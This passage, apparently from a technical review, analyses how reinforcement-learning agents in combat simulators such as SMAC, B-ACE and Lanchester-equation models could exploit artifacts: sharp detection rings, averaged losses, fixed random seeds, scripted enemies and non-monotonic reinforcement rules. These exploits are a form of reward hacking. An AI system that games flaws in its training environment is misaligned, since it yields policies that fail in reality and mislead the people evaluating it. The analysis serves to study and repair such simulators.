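The simulator's zero is wrong in all three cases, but by very different amounts. An agent can also legitimately exploit a lasting cause. For example, if it can observe the haze, it could learn to fly on hazy days, as a human planner might.

### Shooting from outside the ring and rushing through it

If an agent's weapon reaches farther than the enemy's sensor, the agent can also exploit the circle by stopping just outside it and shooting. With a missile range of 12 km and an enemy sensor range of 10 km, it can fire from 10.1 km at a defender that never learns where the shots come from. Outranging an enemy is an advantage in real combat too, but there the defender gets repeated chances to notice the launcher, and the launch itself may produce a flash, a smoke trail or a radio signal.

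The strategy depends on the simulator's sensor and weapon ranges. It isn't normally available in SMAC, because units see farther than they shoot. It is also hard to use in B-ACE, an open simulator of air combat for training teams of agents (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024). By default, its radar detects everything within 50 nautical miles in a volume 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high. A missile flies for at most 50 seconds at up to 3,600 km/h, so it covers at most about 27 nautical miles, and the shooter has to come well inside the enemy's radar range.

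B-ACE limits radar by angle as well as range. An enemy can detect an aircraft 29 degrees off its nose at 50 miles but not one 31 degrees off its nose at 1 mile. Real fighter radars also have limits on the angles they can search, so an approach from the side isn't necessarily an exploit, though a policy that holds the angle at exactly 31 degrees would be more suspicious.

Inside a cookie-cutter ring, the simulator overstates the chance of detection. Detection is certain, so an agent has no reason to keep using camouflage, a smaller profile or a slow approach if they take extra time. With the inverse cube sensor in the table, a target that passes at 8 km escapes 61 percent of the time, and concealment could improve those odds. The agent has failed to learn a useful skill rather than exploited the simulator, and it would probably rush through places where a careful unit could have slipped by.

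A defending agent can go wrong in a similar way. Given several radars with 10 km rings, it may place them 20 km apart, so that the rings just touch. If the radars follow the inverse cube curve, two neighboring radars together have only a 47 percent chance of detecting a target that flies midway between them. The agent would have had no reason to overlap the radars' coverage or keep a radar in reserve.

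Sharp zones can also combine with exact timing. Cheng cites an example in which a simulated missile site had fixed detection ranges. An aircraft with a large cross-section survived because two interceptions happened to occur where a kill was unlikely. A missile shot down an aircraft with a smaller cross-section on the same path, because the site started tracking it slightly later and the delay moved the interception to a place where a kill was more likely. The less visible aircraft did worse for no reason a tactician would recognize, and an agent could learn to time its entry to exploit this effect. The same concern applies to the sharp-edged gun zones of simulated dogfights.

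All these strategies are inferred from the rules. The B-ACE experiments are a weak test of them because Kuroswiski and colleagues gave their agents a position to defend and awarded points for tracking and hitting enemies, but none for staying unseen. Against an enemy that flew straight without reacting, the agents learned to split up and attack as early as possible. Kuroswiski and colleagues report no agent that skirted the edge of a radar's coverage, but the agents had little reason to do so with those rewards.

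### Replacing the ring with a time to detect

The simplest repair keeps the ring but makes detection take time. Cheng describes a constant-rate sensor, which has the same chance p of success at every look while the target is inside the ring. If the looks are Δt apart, the mean time to detect is μ = Δt/p, and the chance of detection within time t is approximately 1 − exp(−t/μ). The program can draw a single random delay from this distribution when the target enters, which adds almost no computation.

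This removes the certainty of detection inside the circle, but makes detection depend only on how long the aircraft stays there. If the radar looks every 10 seconds and has a 5 percent chance of detection each time, the mean time to detect is 200 seconds. A jet flying at 250 meters a second crosses the whole 20 km circle in 80 seconds, so it escapes detection 67 percent of the time, even if it flies directly over the radar. An agent would learn to keep its visits short and ignore its distance from the radar. Cheng also tries two zones with different mean times, which makes distance matter again but adds a second boundary for an agent to find.

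A graded curve goes further by changing the chance of detection at every distance, but it still has to stop somewhere, if only to save computation. Cheng's most detailed model ignores targets beyond the radar's maximum unambiguous range. How much an agent can gain at such an edge depends on how sharply the chance of detection drops there. If it falls from 0.1 percent per look to zero, 60 looks at a target just inside the edge would detect it only 6 percent of the time, so staying just outside lowers the agent's risk by at most 6 percentage points. In the drone example, the drop hid a 95 percent risk.

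Another easy fix is to draw a new radius for each battle. If R is drawn uniformly between 8 and 14 km, a drone at 10.1 km is inside the circle in 65 percent of battles and can no longer rely on one safe distance. But the edge is still sharp within each battle, so an agent that can tell when the radar has detected it might learn to probe for the edge and then back away.

### What a detailed radar model costs

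Detailed sensor models have long required a lot of resources. According to Perri, modelers in 1977 commonly assumed that a side knew about a fixed percentage of targets, depending on their type and distance from the front. Two of the four alternatives in the review, including SCREEN, simulated individual detections with random draws, but took too many resources to run many times. Preparing a three-day operation by one brigade for SCREEN took about two weeks of coding. Perri recommended a model that used look-up tables for individual detections, partly because of the data, time and resources available, but even that model needed modification.

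Kuroswiski and colleagues say B-ACE uses a fixed radar volume partly because a more detailed model would need more computation and details of the sensor and target. Cheng's results suggest that the computing demand can be lower than it seems, provided that most of the calculations are done before the battles begin. Calculating an F-16's radar cross-section from a single angle took about a minute. A flat circle of angles at half-degree steps needs 720 calculations, which take up to a day on a personal computer. A full sphere needs 129,600, or 90 days at the same rate, so Cheng used a computing cluster for the complex shapes.

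After that, the simulator only has to look up each angle in a table. Cheng's model included the turning antenna, the random variation in the echo and the F-16's changing cross-section, yet a desktop computer ran 1,281 versions of the scenario 100 times each in minutes. Each run involved only one radar and one aircraft, so a large battle would take longer. Even so, the need for speed is a stronger reason to avoid calculating radar reflections during training than to avoid graded sensors altogether.

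More detail also gives an agent more to exploit. In the calculations, the F-16 reflects radar strongly from the front, back and sides but weakly from the diagonals. Cheng suggests looking for a zigzag route that keeps a diagonal toward the radar for as long as possible. This might be a real tactic that a cookie-cutter sensor would not reveal. However, the calculations are for a perfectly conducting aircraft in level flight and a single radar frequency. A real aircraft banks as it turns, which exposes a different side to the radar, so a policy that relied on half-degree differences in the table could fail.

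### Fitted models and the edges they leave

A common compromise is to run the detailed model many times in advance and fit a simple equation to the results. Lum did this with 270 runs of TAC BRAWLER, and the equation explained 88 percent of the variation in detection range. In six new situations, its predictions differed from the simulator's average by 0 to 7.7 nautical miles, which is reasonable given that the detection range in each situation had a standard deviation of 7 to 12 miles.

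But Lum's equation holds only within set limits. The target's cross-section must lie between 1 and 10 square meters and its altitude between 200 and 1,000 feet, and the searching aircraft must be within 10 degrees of its nose. With altitudes and speeds at their middle values, the equation reduces to:

range = 96.2 + 37.0s − 15.6s², where s = (cross-section − 5.5) ÷ 4.5

At 10 square meters, this gives a detection range of 118 nautical miles. The range peaks just beyond that limit, at about 10.8 square meters, then falls to 53 nautical miles at 20 square meters and to zero at a little over 23. Lum states the equation's limits clearly. But if a programmer forgot to enforce them in a simulator where the cross-section changed with the viewing angle, an aircraft could disappear by turning its broad side to the radar. A learning agent would have a strong incentive to find that mistake.

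Enforcing the limits creates a different problem. Lum suggests fitting a second equation for targets between 1,000 and 5,000 feet, but two separately fitted equations will rarely agree exactly where they meet. If the lower one gave a detection range of 90 miles at 1,000 feet and the upper one gave 100, an aircraft could get 10 miles closer undetected by descending a few feet. A programmer could blend the two equations across a band of altitudes, which would remove the jump but not the errors on either side.

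Cheng's fitted models are more accurate. The equation for time to detect explained 99.3 percent of the variation in the data, and the one for the chance of detection scored 0.94 on a similar measure. The average time to detect did not differ significantly from the detailed model's, but the spread did. Cheng warns that such a model smooths the results and tends to hide unusual events. One such event may be an F-16 briefly facing the radar at a strongly reflecting angle. If the fitted equation averages this out, an agent can turn through that angle without raising its risk of detection, and the high average accuracy will not reveal the problem.

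Tolk warns that linked simulators can also create an unfair fight if they represent sensors differently, for example when one side's sensor sees through an obstacle that blocks the other's. An agent on the favored side could learn to wait behind such obstacles and attack enemies that cannot see it, even if each simulator's sensor model seemed reasonable on its own.

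## Losses computed as averages

Simulators that use the Lanchester equations subtract an average loss at each step instead of modeling individual shots, so a company of 14 tanks may have 13.7 left a minute later. Such a model is usually deterministic, meaning that the same start and actions always give the same result. A stochastic model draws losses at random, so the same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

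*Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat* (McLennan-Smith et al., 2019) states that battlefield simulation has traditionally relied on deterministic models, often derived from Lanchester's equations, in which the starting conditions determine the outcome. An agent trained in such a model can treat any favorable fight as a certain victory, however narrow its advantage.

### Lanchester's equations for aimed fire

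Suppose side A has A units and side B has B units. Each unit of B destroys b units of A per hour on average, and each unit of A destroys a units of B. The rates of loss are then:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

These equations describe aimed fire. In them, every surviving unit can always find a target, all units can shoot at once, and a unit that destroys its target immediately switches to another. The rate at which targets are destroyed doesn't depend on how many are left. Units on the same side are identical, no reinforcements arrive, and both sides fight to the end, although real units usually withdraw well before that.

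Multiplying the first equation by 2aA and the second by 2bB gives −2abAB on the right-hand side of both. Subtracting one from the other leaves zero, so one quantity stays constant throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, A wins. The result is called the "square law" because a side's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. A side that faces three times its own number needs units nine times as good to draw.

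If three units attack two of equal quality, with a = b = 1, the constant is 9 − 4 = 5, so the attackers have √5, or about 2.24, units left when the defenders reach zero. The battle takes about 48 minutes, and the attackers win every time.

### The same fight with random losses

Real units are destroyed one at a time, and chance has a say in which side loses the next one. A simple stochastic version keeps the same rates of fire but makes each loss a random event. With equal quality, the chance that the next loss falls on B is A/(A + B), because that is A's share of the units firing. If P(A, B) is the probability that A wins, then:

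P(A, B) = [A × P(A, B − 1) + B × P(A − 1, B)] ÷ (A + B)

P is 1 when B has no units left and 0 when A has none. The calculation works up from the smallest fights:

- One against one is even, so P(1, 1) = 1/2, and by the same symmetry P(2, 2) = 1/2.
- P(2, 1) = (2 × 1 + 1 × 1/2) ÷ 3 = 5/6.
- P(3, 1) = (3 × 1 + 1 × 5/6) ÷ 4 = 23/24.
- P(3, 2) = (3 × 23/24 + 2 × 1/2) ÷ 5 = 0.775.

The three attackers therefore lose 22.5 percent of battles. They win with all three units surviving in 45 percent, with two surviving in 23 percent and with one surviving in 9 percent.

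The deterministic model gets even the average wrong. Over many random battles, the attackers finish with an average of 1.91 units, counting defeats as zero, while Lanchester's equations give 2.24. The equations follow the average closely only while neither side is likely to have run out of units, which stops being true almost immediately in a fight this small.

### What certain victory rewards

In the deterministic model, an agent that is certain to win with three units has little reason to send a fourth, which only reduces the attackers' losses from 0.76 of a unit to 0.54. With random losses, the fourth unit cuts the risk of defeat from 22.5 percent to 8.1 percent, and a fifth cuts it to 2.4 percent. If the reward is mostly for winning, the agent will look for the smallest force that still wins and use the spare units elsewhere. Perla's *Approximation Techniques and Optimal Decision Making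 for Stochastic Lanchester Models* treats a commander's choice of how much force to commit under random losses as a problem in statistical decision theory.

A slight advantage in numbers is unreliable even when both forces are large. The equations for average losses predict that 101 units will always beat 100, with 14 survivors, but when losses are random, the larger side wins only about 55 percent of the time.

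The error grows when a plan needs several victories in a row. Suppose an agent sends a fresh group of three against each of four enemy pairs, and the mission fails if any attack fails. The mission always succeeds in the deterministic model, but with random losses it succeeds with probability 0.775⁴, or about 36 percent.

A reserve is worthless in the first case and very valuable in the second. If three more units are held back to renew the first attack that fails, the mission's chance of success rises from 36 to 72 percent. In about four failures out of ten, the failed attack has already destroyed one of the two defenders. An agent trained on averages never encounters a failed attack of this kind, so it never learns to keep a reserve.

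Fractional survivors give agents another flaw to exploit. After beating one pair, the attackers have 2.24 units left in the deterministic model. They can then beat a second pair and finish with one unit, because 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. Two whole units against two would only have drawn, so the victory depends on about a quarter of a unit. In the stochastic version, the three attackers beat both pairs 48 percent of the time. A fraction of a unit has no physical meaning for a single tank or ship, but it makes more sense for a battalion, which can lose three-quarters of its strength and still have soldiers who shoot.

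Random losses do not always change which plan is best. Suppose an agent has eight units and faces three enemy posts, two held by two units each and one by a single unit. It can attack all three posts with groups of three, three and two, or attack only the two larger posts with four units each. In the deterministic model, the wider attack is better because it takes three posts instead of two. If each post earns a point, the wider attack is still better with random losses, taking an average of 2.38 posts against 1.84. It is a model-only strategy only if one failed attack loses the whole battle, because it then succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the narrower attack.

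All of these strategies are inferences from the equations, and the forces are invented.

### Area fire and the value of massing

Lanchester's other model describes area fire, in which each side shoots into a region where it believes the enemy to be, without aiming at particular targets. A shell destroys whatever lies within its lethal area. If A's units are spread over a fixed region, twice as many units means twice as many in the path of each shell. A's losses therefore depend on its own numbers as well as on B's:

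dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The coefficients a and b now include the size of the region and the lethal area of a shell, so they are not interchangeable with those for aimed fire. Both sides' loss rates contain the same product AB, so aA − bB stays constant, and a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square.

A fight can also follow this "linear law" when the ground allows only one-to-one duels, as in a narrow street where the extra units have to wait their turn. The choice of formula changes both the cost of a fight and, sometimes, the winner:

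| Fight | Aimed fire | Area fire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 2 of equal quality | the 3 win, 2.24 left | the 3 win, 1 left |
| 4 units against 2, then against another 2 | the 4 win, 2.83 left | draw |
| 2 units of double quality against 3 | the 3 win, 1 left | the 2 win, 0.5 left |

In the middle row, each side has four units, but one side fights the other's units in two separate groups, one after the other. This turns an even fight into a clear victory under aimed fire but gives no advantage under area fire. An agent that trains with the aimed-fire equation will therefore learn to mass its units against one part of the enemy at a time. This is also standard military advice, and it becomes an exploit when the agent takes it to an extreme.

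The aimed-fire equation doesn't limit how many units can fire effectively at the same targets. At 3 against 2, the larger side loses two units for every three it destroys. At 30 against 2, it loses two for every 30, as if all 30 had a clear shot at the same two targets. On real ground, some of them would be behind a building or behind each other. The enemy might also respond to a dense mass with artillery, which is better modeled as area fire. If the simulator applies the aimed-fire equation to every weapon, the agent gets the full benefit of massing without the risk.

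Using area fire throughout would create the opposite error, because an agent would gain nothing by concentrating its units even where they had clear shots. Using both formulas avoids both errors but lets the agent choose which formula applies. Suppose the program switches from aimed to area fire at 2 km. The agent with two high-quality units, from the last row of the table, then loses at 1.9 km and wins at 2.1 km. A victory that depends on those 200 meters comes from the change of formula, although keeping a superior enemy at a distance can be good tactics.

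Random losses also change the outcome of battles under area fire. If the units on both sides are equally effective, the next loss is equally likely to fall on either side, whatever their numbers. Three units then beat two in 11 of 16 battles, or 69 percent, compared with 77.5 percent under aimed fire. In the deterministic version, the three units again win 100 percent of the time.

### Agents trained with fixed and random losses

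In *Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations*, Boron and Darken (2020), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, trained agents under both deterministic and stochastic Lanchester combat. A small group of mobile units attacked stationary defenders. According to Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, the ground was flat and featureless and the starting positions were fixed. The battles were two units against one, two against two, and three against two.

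The agents learned stable, optimal tactics in these battles. With deterministic losses, TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update, appeared to do better than two alternatives. The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, determined whether the agents learned mass (concentrating strength at the decisive point) or economy of force (using as little strength as possible elsewhere). So an agent's preference for massing can come from a training setting as well as from the loss equation. In their summary, Cannon and Goericke mention no agent that exploited averaged losses.

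The formulas show why even a direct comparison between the two kinds of combat would be hard to interpret. Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, built on Boron's code and gives them as:

deterministic damage = efficiency × attacker's strength

stochastic damage = efficiency × attacker's strength × a random number between 0 and 1

Each unit in Ballard's experiment started with a strength of 150, and efficiency was 0.1, so a fresh attacker did exactly 15 points of damage in the deterministic version. The stochastic version multiplied this by a random number between 0 and 1, which halved the average damage. If agents behaved differently under the two formulas, the cause could be the randomness or the lower average damage. Drawing the number between 0 and 2 would have kept the average at 15.

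This randomness is also much milder than that from losing whole units. A full-strength attacker needs about 20 average hits to destroy a fresh opponent. Over 20 hits the high and low draws largely cancel, so the total typically varies by only about 13 percent. An agent trained this way would meet some uncertainty, but probably a much lower rate of upsets than the 22.5 percent in the three-against-two example.

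Ballard ran 304 training runs, with two or five units on each side. The choice of formula had no significant effect on training time in seconds. Each run had a set number of policy updates, so training time mainly reflects the amount of computation and is a poor measure of how hard the agents found it to learn. The result does suggest that drawing random numbers adds almost no computing time.

Later work at the same school used averaged losses. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2023) describes Atlatl's combat model as deterministic. Cannon and Goericke also trained their agents in Atlatl, where damage is the attacker's strength multiplied by 0.5 and by factors for the weapon, target and terrain. A unit whose strength falls below 50 percent leaves the game.

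In Cannon and Goericke's simplest battle, two Blue units of strength 100 attack one Red unit that stays put and shoots back. They could work out by hand that Blue does best when both its units arrive next to Red together. Red then does 50 points of damage to one of them, and the two Blue units do 25 and 50 in reply, reducing Red to 25, which removes it. From fixed starting positions, three of five agents began to play perfectly after a few thousand training steps.

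The damaged Blue unit finishes with exactly 50 points. Since only units below 50 disappear, it stays in the game and fires the next turn. If Red's shot did a random amount of damage centered on 50, that unit would disappear about half the time. Arriving together might still be Blue's best plan, but the simulator overstates its value. This advantage was part of the best solution the rules allowed, so the agents didn't have to search for it.

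### When averages are good enough

Averages work best for large forces with a clear difference in strength. In the random version of aimed fire, a side with a three-to-two advantage loses 22.5 percent of battles at 3 against 2, 13.9 percent at 6 against 4, and 6.1 percent at 12 against 8. At 150 against 100, it loses fewer than one battle in a million. The effect of chance on losses grows more slowly than the forces do, so it matters proportionally less in large battles.

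For the same reason, the percentage advantage an agent needs for a fairly safe victory shrinks as the forces grow. Against 100 units, it needs about 111 to win 90 percent of the time, an advantage of 11 percent. Against 10,000 units, an advantage of about 1 percent is enough. But an agent that looks for the smallest winning margin can still find attacks within that 1 percent, where each side is about equally likely to win.

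These calculations assume that losses are independent. If one commander's mistake or one night of bad weather affects a whole army, adding more units does little to average out the effect.

The strongest defense of averaging holds even if Lanchester's equations aren't literally true. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, argue that the simple equations with fixed coefficients are largely irrelevant to the US Defense Department's simulations. Those programs may use a Lanchester equation for one close fight in one time step, but the coefficients change with terrain, preparation, tactics and other conditions. Davis and colleagues also reject the common claim that the equations are valid only for identical, static forces under perfect control, comparing the equations to the ideal gas law, which does not require gas molecules to be tiny billiard balls.

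They suggest that many small processes in a large battle, such as concentration and counterconcentration or ambush and withdrawal, may offset one another. The total could then follow a fairly simple rule even though no single fight does. They call this only a reasonable hypothesis and say modelers do not know when it is correct. Fits to historical battles have not settled the matter. Critics see little empirical support for Lanchester's laws, and analysts still disagree about when any simple equation describes real losses.

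Davis and colleagues identify cases where averaging fails. One is a fight between individual weapon systems, where the details of position can dominate. Another is a fight in which one side can consistently exploit a longer range, so nothing offsets its advantages. This is a particular problem for training because a learning agent searches for such advantages. If it finds a way to shoot first in every fight, the advantages no longer balance out and the average is no longer reasonable, but the program continues to use the old coefficients.

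Averages also fail when a battle can end in two very different ways. When three units fight two, the side with three has 1.91 survivors on average, but the most common result is that all three survive, followed by two survivors and defeat, which are almost equally likely. A planner or agent deciding whether to launch a follow-up attack needs the probability of each outcome.

Modelers have accepted these problems partly to save computation. Davis and colleagues say that early modelers assumed deterministic behavior in part because they lacked the computing power for the alternative. *Adapting the Dynamic Allocation of Fires and Sensors (DAFS) Model* (Hattaway, 2008) reports that all the maritime combat models the US Navy then used were highly detailed but deterministic, with no measure of variance and no statistical way to judge risk. A single run could take hundreds of hours, so repeating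 it to measure variation would have been impractical. Hattaway instead adapted a simpler stochastic model that could be run many times.

Random draws take little computation in a small fight. A battle between 100 units and 100 has at most 199 losses, and a program can decide which side suffers each one with a single random number. The extra battles an agent needs to learn which plan is better take more computation. In a deterministic model, one battle per plan is enough. With random losses, an agent needs roughly 50 battles with each plan to tell reliably that four units beat two more often than three do, and about 14,000 to distinguish a 77.5 percent chance of winning from 78.5 percent. A training run of tens of thousands of battles is more than long enough for the first comparison but may be too short for the second.

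## Battles that repeat exactly

A simulator that subtracts average losses has no randomness in its combat results. If every battle also starts from the same positions and the enemy follows a script, the same orders always produce the same battle. An agent can then win by memorizing one sequence of moves, without learning how to respond to an enemy.

Let s₀ be the starting situation and aₜ the agent's action at step t. The simulator computes each new situation with a fixed rule f, which includes the enemy's script:

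sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A closed-loop policy looks at the state sₜ before it chooses the action aₜ. In a fully repeatable battle, s₀ is always the same, so the policy chooses the same a₀, which leads to the same s₁, and so on to the end. An open-loop policy, which knows only the time step, could replay those actions and get the same result. The best open-loop policy therefore does as well as the best closed-loop one.

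A battle can repeat exactly even when the simulator decides losses at random. Computers usually produce random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same list. If every battle uses the same seed, an agent can learn which attacks will succeed. Suppose an assault has a 5 percent chance of success, and small changes in the agent's earlier moves alter which random numbers the simulator uses for it. If the agent tries 100 variations with independent draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. That variation will then succeed in every training battle, although it would fail 19 times in 20 with fresh random numbers.

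### Winning SMAC battles without seeing them

Ellis and colleagues tested whether SMAC has this problem. They trained teams whose agents received only their own identity and the time step, and compared them with teams that received the usual observations as well. They used two training methods, MAPPO and QMIX, which estimates the future reward of the whole team's actions. QMIX trained blind teams only on the maps that MAPPO's blind teams had not completely solved. The win rates, averaged over three training runs, fell into these groups:

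| Battle | Blind teams' results |
|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | same win rate as sighted teams |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | same win rate as sighted teams |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | same win rate as sighted teams |
| Zerglings and Banelings on each side | same win rate as sighted teams |
| 8 marines against 9 | high, but well below sighted teams |
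| 27 marines against 30 | high, but well below sighted teams |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | good with QMIX, nothing learned with MAPPO |
| Marines, marauders and a medical aircraft on each side | good with QMIX |
| 5 marines against 6 | no good policy |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | no good policy |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings in a corridor | no good policy |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | no good policy |

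The last four were the only SMAC maps on which neither method found a good blind policy. On two of them, the five marines and the Hydralisks, Fu and colleagues also found that a two-step delay reduced ordinary agents' win rates to almost zero. Up-to-date information seems to matter much more there than on many other maps.

The agents still had the list of permitted actions, which shows which enemies are within range. A team could therefore learn an order of preference for each time step, such as attacking enemy 1 if possible and otherwise enemy 2, and would then switch targets when enemy 1 died. Such a policy reacts a little to the battle, so the experiment somewhat overstates how well a fixed sequence of moves can perform.

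The experiment with blind teams doesn't prove that ordinary SMAC agents memorize sequences, since Ellis and colleagues had taken the observations away. In a second experiment, they recorded thousands of battles by skilled QMIX teams that could see, then trained another network to reproduce the teams' estimates of future reward without showing it any features of the battle. The error peaked at about 15 percent of the average estimate and was 5 to 10 percent for most of the battle. The estimates were predictable even on maps where the blind teams had failed. A skilled team's battles must therefore be very similar, whether or not the team pays attention to what it sees.

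### Random teams and starting positions

The repair, SMACv2, draws each side's units at random from three types, with fixed probabilities, and varies the starting positions. In some battles, the learning team starts at random points on one side of the map, with the enemy at the mirrored positions. In others, it starts in the center, with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives units their true sight and attack ranges from the game, with a minimum attack range of 2. SMAC had used the same ranges for every unit type.

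Ellis and colleagues then repeated the test on SMACv2. After 10 million training steps, blind agents had found no good policy on any map, including those where sighted agents won often. Hiding all features increased the error in the reward estimates by at least 12 percent of the average estimate on the SMACv2 maps they tested, compared with at most 7 percent on the SMAC maps.

The repair covers only the kinds of variation that Ellis and colleagues chose. Training and test battles come from the same distribution, and the enemy is still the game's built-in opponent. Researchers also still use the original SMAC maps. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) reports win rates of 59 to 78 percent on them for a method that teaches agents to communicate.

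### An enemy without a commander

StarCraft II's built-in AI, on its "very difficult" setting, is supposed to control the enemy in SMAC. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), who built an open-source copy of SMAC called *SMAClite*, began to doubt this because the enemy units they watched seemed to behave very simply.

A test of three SMAC battles kept the random seed constant, had the learning side choose its actions at random, and changed only the difficulty level. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game altogether changed neither the behavior nor the rewards.

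The enemy's only order comes from a script in the map file, which tells the units to march toward a point, usually where the learning team starts, and attack anything they meet on the way. Each unit still picks its own targets automatically, but the force never gets an order to retreat, hold units in reserve or flank. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out SMAC's standard test conditions, which forbid changing the AI's difficulty, but that setting has no effect, at least in these three battles.

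Many tactics work well against an enemy like this. In one SMAClite battle, two Stalkers fight a stationary defensive structure. One Stalker draws the structure's fire until it is nearly dead, then backs away so that the structure shoots at the other. In another battle, the agents' Zerglings retreat while their Banelings, which explode, charge into the oncoming enemy. Both tactics are reasonable, but an enemy commander who noticed the second one could stop advancing.

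Even with the same simple enemy, the learned behavior depended on details of the program. Michalski and colleagues moved teams trained in SMAClite to SMAC without further training. The score of the team of 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots fell from 20 to 9.0, and that of the team holding the corridor fell from 20.3 to 4.5. SMAClite has no attack animations and handles collisions differently, and its Zerglings are worse at surrounding a line of Zealots. Michalski and colleagues emphasize that all six teams they moved did better in SMAC than their barely trained versions, so some skill carried over.

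### Replacing the script

Researchers have known for some time that scripted opponents are a problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *StarCraft+* that agents commonly learn to exploit weaknesses in a preset enemy and then do poorly against others. Ganger and Leal (2022) warn in *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments* that scripted opponents can lead to unrealistic assumptions about how a human would act. They cite both TigerClaw and the Lanchester experiments of Boron and Darken as work with opponents that don't learn.

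Ganger and Leal trained three agents to play a small jamming game through self-play, in which an agent learns by fighting copies of itself. In the final comparison, all three won every game against a scripted baseline. But when the agents played each other, the third lost all 40 of its games. Games against the script could reveal a bad agent but couldn't distinguish a strong agent from a mediocre one.

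Every set of ten games in that comparison also ended 10 to 0. The agents may have differed greatly in strength, or each pair may have played nearly the same game ten times. If a game repeats exactly, winning it nine more times adds no evidence that the winner is stronger.

Several newer testbeds vary the opponent. SMAC-HARD, as *MARPO* (2025) describes it, mixes scripts, switches between them at random and allows self-play. *AVA* (2025) has three scripts for each battle, such as an early rush or a defensive stance, and picks one at random during testing. *SLICR* (2026) uses teams trained with other methods as fixed opponents. Li and colleagues let both sides keep learning.

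An agent trained against just a few scripted opponents could still learn to identify each one from its opening moves and replay a memorized response. Opponents that keep learning are harder to memorize, but both sides still fight under the same rules. If those rules reward a strategy that works only in the simulator, self-play may teach it to both agents.

### How one more unit can lose a battle

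An agent can also exploit repeatable battles when small changes in a plan have large, erratic effects. In the RAND study *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) showed that a side in a simple deterministic model can do worse with more forces. They traced this to rules that send reinforcements depending on the state of the battle.

A smaller, invented battle shows the mechanism. Red starts with 100 units and never withdraws. At each step, each side loses a tenth as many units as the enemy has. Blue has a reserve of 100 units, which it calls as soon as Red outnumbers it at least two to one. The reserve arrives three steps later. If Blue ever has fewer than 25 units on the field, counting any reserve that has just arrived, it withdraws and loses.

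| Step | Blue starts with 50 | Blue starts with 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 against 100, calls the reserve | 51 against 100, no call |
| 1 | 40.0 against 95.0 | 41.0 against 94.9, calls the reserve |
| 2 | 30.5 against 91.0 | 31.5 against 90.8 |
| 3 | 21.4 left, reserve arrives, 121.4 against 88.0 | 22.4 against 87.6, withdraws |

When Blue starts with 50 units, it wins with about 80 left. When it starts with 51, it looks slightly too strong to need help at first, so it calls for the reserve one step later and withdraws one step before the reserve would have arrived.

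This happens repeatedly as Blue's starting force grows. Blue wins with 45 to 50 units, loses with 51 to 53, wins with 54 to 57, loses with 58 to 61, and wins with 62 or 63. It then loses with every force from 64 to 103 because the call comes too late or not at all.

The model that Dewar and colleagues studied has more of these rules, and both sides follow them. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the details:

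| Rule | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reinforcements when | Red has at least 4 times as many troops, or Blue falls below 80% of its starting force | Red has at most 2.5 times as many troops, or falls below 80% of its starting force |
| Withdraws when | Red has at least 10 times as many troops, or Blue falls below 70% of its starting force | Red has at most 1.5 times as many troops, or falls below 70% of its starting force |
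| Loses at each step | Red's troops ÷ 2,048 | Blue's troops ÷ 512 |

Each side can call up to five blocks of 300 reinforcements, and each block arrives 70 steps after it is called. An arriving block changes the ratio of forces and can lead the other side to call a block, which changes the ratio again when it arrives. A few extra soldiers at the start can therefore alter the timing of every later call.

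When Blue starts with 900 troops, Red loses if it starts with fewer than about 2,800 and wins if it starts with more, as expected. When Blue starts with 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting force increases from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard sampled other settings of the model and found erratic results in 78 of 144 sets of battles, each varying one pair of settings, such as the two sides' starting forces.

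Even exact repetition depends on the computer's arithmetic. Vinyard ran a version of the model without withdrawals in both ordinary and higher precision. After about 3,280 steps, rounding errors had made the force ratios in the two runs differ by more than 1, enough to change which side called for help. A policy that relies on such a result could fail when someone runs the same battle with different software.

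### How an optimizer finds the lucky side

A learning agent keeps the plans that win, so it tends to end up on the favorable side of these jumps. In the invented battle, an agent that must send at least 60 units will discover that 62 and 63 win and nearby numbers lose. Because the simulator repeats exactly, the agent wins every time and has no reason to avoid numbers so close to losing ones.

Now suppose breakdowns and late arrivals change Blue's real starting force by up to two units either way, with all five possible changes equally likely. A plan to send 62 units then wins only 40 percent of the time. If the agent can send fewer, a plan to send 47 would win every time. But if its reward also favors saving units, it will choose 45, the smallest force that wins in the simulator, and win only 60 percent of the time.

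Neither Dewar and colleagues nor Vinyard trained learning agents, so this exploit is inferred from the rules. Agents may be able to use it in larger simulators too. Dewar and colleagues showed that bigger, more complex models can have the same problem, and Vinyard reports that analysts later found similar behavior in the US Army's Vector-in-Command model.

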